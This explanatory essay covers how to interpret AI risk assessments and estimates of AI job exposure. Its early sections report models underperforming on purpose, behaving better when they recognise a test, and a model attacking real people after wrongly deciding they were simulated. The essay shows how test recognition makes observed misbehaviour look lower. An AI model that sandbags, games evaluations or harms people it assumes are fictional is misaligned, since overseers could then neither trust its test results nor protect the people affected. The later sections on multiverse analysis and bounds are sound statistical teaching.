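METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

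Anthropic's argument mentions limited capability, so the two sides differ in how much weight they give it, which matters as models improve. Suppose the developer puts the chance of serious misalignment at 1% and the chance that a misaligned model would succeed at 20%, while the reviewer puts them at 20% and 1%. Both estimate the risk at 0.2% and call it low. If later models become capable enough to succeed every time, the developer's estimate rises to 1% and the reviewer's to 20%. Someone who recorded only that both sides called the risk low would have no warning that their estimates would diverge.

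Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much better access for its November assessment of automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside reader can compare the two organisations' reasoning on misalignment but has to trust much of METR's judgment on research speed.

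### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem with no close equivalent in the dispute over jobs. A clerk who fears losing a job may exaggerate its difficulty in a survey, but the work itself doesn't change because an economist is rating it.

According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported at the end of 2025 that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that it had no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, described frontier models as increasingly able to tell when they are being tested and to adjust their behaviour. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how much can be learned from scenarios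 built to tempt a model into misbehaving. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Let $b$ be how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, $b_T$ how often it misbehaves when it does, and $r$ the share of tests it recognises. The tester will observe

$$(1-r)\,b + r\,b_T$$

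If the model misbehaves 4% of the time in real use and never when it recognises a test, a tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2% when the model recognises half the tests and 0.2% when it recognises 95% of them. The model looks ten times safer in the second case, although its behaviour in real use is the same.

Anthropic tries to measure recognition from a model's internal activity as well as from its written reasoning. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company says little about how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without this information, a reader can't correct the audit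 results, because $b_T$ may be higher or lower than $b$.

A higher $b_T$ is a real possibility. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who weren't involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A tester who excused bad behaviour whenever the model called the situation a simulation would have excused the kind of reasoning that accompanied a real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

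Capability tests can score a model too high or too low. Undetected cheating inflates scores, and AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. Scores are too low when a model deliberately underperforms, which is worse for threshold decisions because they rely on failures to rule out danger. If a model might be failing on purpose, its score is only a lower limit on what it can do. Testers can raise that limit by training the model on similar tasks or rewarding it for success, but they can't be sure the new score reflects its full ability.

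## Reporting a range: a worked example

An analyst usually ends up with several defensible figures and has to decide what to publish, whether the claim is about work or danger. This example uses an invented workplace of 100 people, which is small enough to follow every choice from the test results to the published claim. The workers hold four kinds of job, and testers have tried an AI system on a representative sample of the tasks in each.

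Job B, for example, has a 40-hour week. The system did acceptable work on tasks that fill 18 of those hours (0.45). It did acceptable work on tasks that fill another 14 hours (0.35) only after the testers connected it to extra tools, and it failed at the tasks that fill the remaining 8.

| Job | Workers | Share of time AI handles directly | Further share with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
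| B | 20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| C | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

These shares come from a lenient grader, who accepts work that needs small corrections. In every job, a strict grader accepts only two thirds of the work that the lenient grader accepts. Real graders can differ by more than this. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that switching the AI model used as a judge changed the judge's leniency by up to 56 percentage points.

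If $a_j$ is the share that AI handles directly, $b_j$ the further share with tools, and $g$ is 1 for the lenient grader and two thirds for the strict one, the score of job $j$ is

$$S_j = g\,(a_j + \delta b_j)$$

With half credit, job B scores 0.625 under the lenient grader and 0.417 under the strict one, so at a cut-off of 0.5 its 20 workers count as exposed only under the lenient grader. Repeating this for every job gives twelve headline shares. The last two rows give the average score of all 100 workers, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

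| | No credit (δ = 0) | Half credit (δ = 0.5) | Full credit (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader, cut-off 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Strict grader, cut-off 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Lenient grader, cut-off 0.7 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Strict grader, cut-off 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, lenient grader | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Average score, strict grader | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Partial credit changes the headline share most. Going from no credit to full credit adds up to 50 percentage points, while changing the grader or the cut-off never moves the share by more than 30. Partial credit had a similarly large effect on the 2023 exposure ratings. But its effect depends on the other choices. With the strict grader and a cut-off of 0.7, it doesn't change the share, because even job A never scores above 0.60.

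The average changes less than the headline share because it doesn't depend on whether a job crosses a cut-off. With the lenient grader, the average is 0.30 + 0.29δ, so raising δ from 0.6 to 0.7 moves it only from 0.47 to 0.50. The same change lifts job C above 0.5 and doubles the headline share from 30% to 60%. Henseke and colleagues likewise found that the share of British jobs above 0.5 varied widely across their nine AI raters, while average exposure stayed between 0.29 and 0.46. When the researchers raised the time saving required for a task to count from a quarter to a half, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, although the order of the tasks hardly changed.

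A steady average still cannot replace the headline share when the claim is about how many workers are exposed, because very different shares are compatible with the same average.

### Running every defensible combination

An analyst who tests the result by changing one choice at a time, starting from the lenient grader, half credit and a cut-off of 0.5, gets figures between 10% and 60%. This test misses 0%, which appears only when the strict grader and the higher cut-off are used together. Multiverse analysis avoids this problem by running every defensible combination of choices.

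Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, illustrate the method with a 2014 study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues later ran 1,728 versions of the analysis and found that the result depended on choices such as whether to exclude outliers. That is too many results to read one by one, so Linde and colleagues propose drawing them as a decision tree and keeping only the branches that change the estimate most. An analyst with twelve results can print the table instead.

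The range from 0% to 60% is not a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated random samples. Nobody drew the graders, credits and cut-offs at random, so no such percentage applies to the range. The range also leaves out sampling error. Job A scores 0.53 with the strict grader and no credit. If that score comes from 100 tasks of equal length, its margin of error is about 0.10, so the true score could easily be below 0.5, which would turn 10% into 0%.

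Counting how often each figure appears doesn't help. The most common of the twelve is 10%, which appears five times. Adding a cut-off of 0.95 would produce six more zeros and make 0% the most common, without adding any information about AI. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss this "illusion of probability" and the more cautious alternative of treating every result as possible if the choices behind it are justified. They admit that researchers rarely find this attractive, because it supports much weaker conclusions.

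Henseke and colleagues publish a pooled interval, which adds the disagreement between their raters to the sampling error. They warn that it has no formal coverage, because nine hand-picked models aren't a random sample of all possible raters, and they report the full range next to it.

A range can also be too wide. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion combinations in a study of political science research and concluded that its findings were fragile. According to Linde and colleagues, Auspurg replied that many of the combinations weren't justified, some because they violated the assumptions of the statistical method, and that the estimates were more stable without most of them. Rohrer and colleagues see a more basic problem in that many of the analyses answered different questions, which there is no reason to expect to have the same answer.

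That objection applies to the four jobs too. Giving no credit describes AI as it stands, and giving full credit describes AI with the extra tools. "More than half the working time" and "more than 70%" are also different claims. Once the analyst chooses a claim, any remaining disagreement is between the graders. With a cut-off of 0.5, both graders give 10% for AI without the tools. For AI with the tools, the lenient grader gives 60% and the strict one 30%.

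*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes defensible options from interchangeable ones. An option is defensible if a study using only that option could pass peer review, but two defensible options are not interchangeable if they measure different things. The paper also advises judging whole combinations, because options that work separately may not work together. For instance, a lenient grader suits a claim about saving professionals time, but not a claim about work that nobody will check.

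Analysts should write down their list of options before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who wants a high figure can find a reason to drop the strict grader. People may still disagree about the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran this kind of analysis on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link between technology use and well-being was small, while the other, which looked specifically at girls and social media, found a substantial negative link.

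### Bounds from imperfect measures

Partial identification is a related method from economics. An analyst combines the data with only the assumptions that seem credible and reports every value consistent with both. Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds but are easier to doubt. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) presents bounds as having the advantage that readers can see this trade-off.

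With the lenient grader and a cut-off of 0.5, job B counts once δ is above one seventh, and job C once δ is above two thirds. Suppose the analyst can't justify any particular value of δ but can defend assuming that firms will soon have tools for 20% to 60% of the tool-dependent work in every job. The headline share is 30% throughout that range, so the analyst can report 30% without choosing a value of δ.

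Evidence about the graders can narrow the bounds as well. Suppose the firm's clients review a sample of the work that AI did with the extra tools. In every job, they accept between 65% and 75% of what the lenient grader passed and at most 5% of what it failed. Job C's score of 0.60 then becomes at least

$$0.60 \times 0.65 = 0.39$$

and at most

$$0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.47$$

The same calculation puts job B's score between 0.52 and 0.61. Job A's score is higher, and job D's is lower than job C's. Only jobs A and B count at a cut-off of 0.5, so the client review narrows the range from 30%–60% to a single figure of 30%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that narrowing the bounds takes outside evidence, such as this review, unless AI judges make independent errors.

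*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) applies the method to six real measures of AI exposure. Four are ratings by different AI models, the fifth is the index by Felten and colleagues, and the sixth, by Webb, measures how much job descriptions overlap with AI patents. The paper uses each measure to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed American occupations relative to less exposed ones. The estimates range from −0.262 with Claude 4.5's ratings to +0.023 with the patent measure.

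They treat each measure $M_s$ as a distorted reading of the same hidden exposure $E$:

$$M_s = \mu_s(E) + U_s$$

Here $U_s$ is random error and $\mu_s$ is a smooth, rising curve. The curve bends upwards if, for example, the measure exaggerates differences among highly exposed jobs. Nobody knows the true curves, but comparing the measures shows how much they bend relative to one another. If $B$ is the largest bend in proportion to its slope, the true coefficient can differ from the combined estimate by a fraction of up to about

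$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{8}\,B^2\,(\kappa_4 - 1 - \kappa_3^2)$$

where $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ describe how lopsided and how spread out towards the extremes the distribution of exposure is. With their values of 0.41, 0.13 and 1.59, Δ is about 1.2%. The combined estimate is −0.239, so the bounds are only about 0.003 away on either side. Sampling error matters far more and widens the interval to between −0.419 and −0.064.

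These bounds are narrow partly because Ogut and Yin had already removed the patent measure, which hardly correlates with the other five. They removed it using a rule that didn't depend on the employment results, which is good practice. But the method then only lets them avoid choosing among five similar measures. They still have to choose between two ideas of what exposure is, and they conclude that this choice matters more than the remaining distortion.

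The method also assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated, although four of the five measures come from language models given the same instructions. Ogut and Yin found little correlation among those four after removing what the ratings have in common, but this check can't detect an error that all four share.

The −0.239 estimate also isn't evidence that AI reduced employment. Without 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic favoured office work, the estimate is +0.042 and indistinguishable from zero. The method can't produce a headline share either, because it sets average exposure to 0 and measures exposure in standard deviations, so no point on its scale corresponds to half of a worker's time.

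### A weak claim and a sound one

A careless analyst could summarize the four jobs like this:

> AI can do the jobs of up to 60% of workers.

The 60% requires full credit, the lenient grader and the lower cut-off all at once. "Do the jobs" is also wrong, because job C is included with 40% of its work left over. A sound version is longer:

> In tests in November 2026, 10% of the workers held jobs in which the AI system did acceptable work on tasks filling more than half the working time. With extra tools, the share was 30% by a strict standard and 60% by a lenient one. When the threshold was raised from half to 70% of working time, the share was 0% to 10% without the tools and 0% to 30% with them. These test results are not forecasts of adoption or job losses.

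The sound version leaves out half credit because the testers ran the system both with and without the tools. It could add that AI handled 20% to 30% of all working time without the tools and 39% to 59% with them, assuming everyone works the same hours. If there is room for only one sentence, "AI can handle most of the work in jobs held by one worker in ten, or three to six in ten with better tools" keeps the two most important conditions, though the cut-off and the grading standards should appear nearby.

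### Checking someone else's figure

Few published figures come with all their alternatives, so a reader has to look for the choices behind them:

1. What did the authors score: test items, tasks, projects or whole jobs? Is the claim about the same thing?
2. Who judged, and did a different kind of judge check a sample?
3. How much of the figure depends on tools that firms don't have yet? The figure with no credit for them should be available too.
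4. Where is the cut-off, and how many workers are just above or below it?
5. Does the percentage refer to workers, occupations, hours, wages or test items?
6. If there is a range, which choices produced it, and do they all answer the same question?
7. Has anyone compared the scores with an outcome that the authors didn't use to build them?
8. Which AI system do the scores describe? Mouchel and colleagues point out that employment studies published in 2026 still use exposure scores from 2023.
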